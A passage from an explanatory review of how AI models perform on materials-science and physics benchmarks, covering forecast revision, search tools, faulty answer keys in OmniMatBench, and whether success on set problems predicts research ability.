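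MatScope confirms that a model can calculate well but predict poorly. It doesn't show that people would predict better, because Dong and colleagues report no human scores either. Five of MatScope's eight authors also worked on FrontierMat, so it isn't a fully independent check on that bank.

#### Revising a forecast as results arrive

In a laboratory, researchers often revise their forecasts, because each measurement helps them predict the next. Dong and colleagues imitated this process with 20 real investigations. The model first predicted all the results, then received them one at a time, revising its predictions for the remaining results.

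Early results sometimes helped a great deal. In one investigation, Astra was predicting the density of dislocations, a type of crystal defect, in a stretched aluminum alloy. After seeing the densities at smaller strains, it cut its error from 87% to 7%. In another investigation, it predicted a tensile strength of 445 MPa, revised this to 435 and then 430, and then returned to 445. The measured strength was 431 MPa, so the last revision undid the improvement.

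Across 48 hidden measurements, Astra's score rose from 32.0% to 37.5% and Fable's from 21.4% to 37.7%. Astra's gain could be due to chance, but Fable's probably isn't. Astra got seven predictions nearly right at the start, but only four of them stayed that accurate throughout.

A model can also make the right choice for reasons that don't support it. In one design task, Fable picked the heat treatment in the reference answer, although it predicted that this treatment would not meet the required minimum strengths. A grader that checked only the choice would have given it full marks.

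Access to the literature helped little. Dong and colleagues gave Astra and Fable a search tool for 20 tasks that both had partly failed, and excluded the papers that contained the answers. On the parts they had failed, Astra's score rose by 1.6 points and Fable's by 4.2. These gains may overstate the benefit of search, because a model tends to do a little better when it repeats questions chosen for its failures. The agents also misapplied what they found. One used figures for a different aluminum alloy cooled under different conditions.

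### Specialized engineering

*OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,171 questions in 19 subfields, including several that other banks neglect, such as welding, gemstones and the molding of composites. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.372 out of 1. Two doctoral students in materials science averaged 0.311 on a sample of the questions. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the model surpasses experts, because the students had no computing tools and had to follow strict formatting rules. Two students also can't be specialists in all 19 subfields.

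The scores varied widely by subfield, from 0.211 to 0.557 for Claude Opus 4.7. Liu and colleagues found that models did worse in areas such as metallurgical engineering, electronic materials and composite molding than in materials chemistry. But the models did comparatively well in welding, so they don't always do poorly in specialized subjects.

One question shows the kind of knowledge that models lacked. It includes a drawing of a machine that uses two screws to push molten plastic into a chamber and then injects it into a mold. The model described how twin-screw extruders work in general but left out the injection. Such a textbook summary would earn some credit in an exam, but it wouldn't help someone repair this machine.

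The low scores don't all reflect missing knowledge, because some of the published "model errors" are faults in the bank. One question asks what force breaks an alumina rod with a radius R of 1 cm, resting on supports a distance L of 10 cm apart, if the stress σ at fracture is 400 MPa. For a round rod loaded in the middle,

F = πR³σ/L = π × (0.01)³ × 400,000,000 / 0.1 ≈ 12,566 newtons.

GPT-5.5 gave this answer. The answer key gives 4.2 newtons because its author entered the stress as 400,000 pascals and included a stray factor of three. Liu and colleagues list the case as a unit conversion error by the model. In other published cases, the grader rejected "9 h 40 min" because the key has "9 hours 40 minutes", and marked 0.0157 wrong although 0.01 × √2.45 rounds to that value.

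Liu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate types of error, so the cases don't show how common such faults are. In another of the team's tests, the models were given the correct formulas for a sample of 458 questions, and the best score was still only 35.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to apply formulas even when they are given them, but faulty answer keys and rigid formats would also keep the score low.

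### From set problems to open ones

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can do research is to give it an unsolved problem. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents built on GPT models, similar to those that had succeeded with open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than their counterparts had in mathematics, and by September 2026 they had not fully solved any of the problems. In the same paper, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt.

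The trial is suggestive, but Ansari and colleagues describe it in only a few sentences. They don't name the problems or say how long the agents worked or how close they came. Most physicists also fail to solve most open problems, so a handful of failures doesn't show that the agents are worse than a good researcher. The failures do show that a high score on set problems doesn't guarantee success on open ones.

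It is still reasonable to think that success on set problems predicts research ability. Physics departments assume this when they use exams to select students. Theorists also spend much of their time on calculations like those in TheoPhysEval, and Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would until recently have made suitable first research projects. The most encouraging precedent is in mathematics, where models first mastered set problems and AI agents have since solved major open ones, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

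AI has contributed to physics as well. As an example of experts using agents in their research, Chandra and colleagues cite a proof by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about jamming, the transition in which a crowded material such as sand becomes rigid. They also cite a nine-loop calculation by Claude as an example of a well-defined problem that an agent solved on its own. Ansari and colleagues mention new results that models derived with expert guidance or outside checks, including Brenner and colleagues' solution of an open problem.

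The argument against is that those results came from mathematics, where a conjecture already states what has to be proved and a computer can often check the proof. An open problem in physics may not even specify what would count as a solution, and the researcher may have to choose an approximation or decide that a different quantity is worth calculating. Question banks leave this work out because the question writer has already done it. Exams can predict research ability in people because students who pass them go on to learn the rest of research through years of supervised work. A model may learn to solve set problems without learning the rest, especially since tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to train on.

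The first view seems better supported for work that a physicist directs, and the second for work that an agent does alone. A score of 98% on TheoPhysEval is strong evidence that a physicist can hand over a well-defined calculation and usually get the right answer, but it is little evidence that the model can choose which calculation to do next. The evidence is weaker for experimental materials science, even when a person is in charge, because the models' predictions of measurements are so imprecise.

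Researchers could give the same open problems to agents built on many different models and see whether the models with higher scores on set problems get further. The Yale team tried only agents built on GPT models. To test how well models choose problems, physicists could rate research proposals without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Their ratings would be only a first indication, since it can take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.
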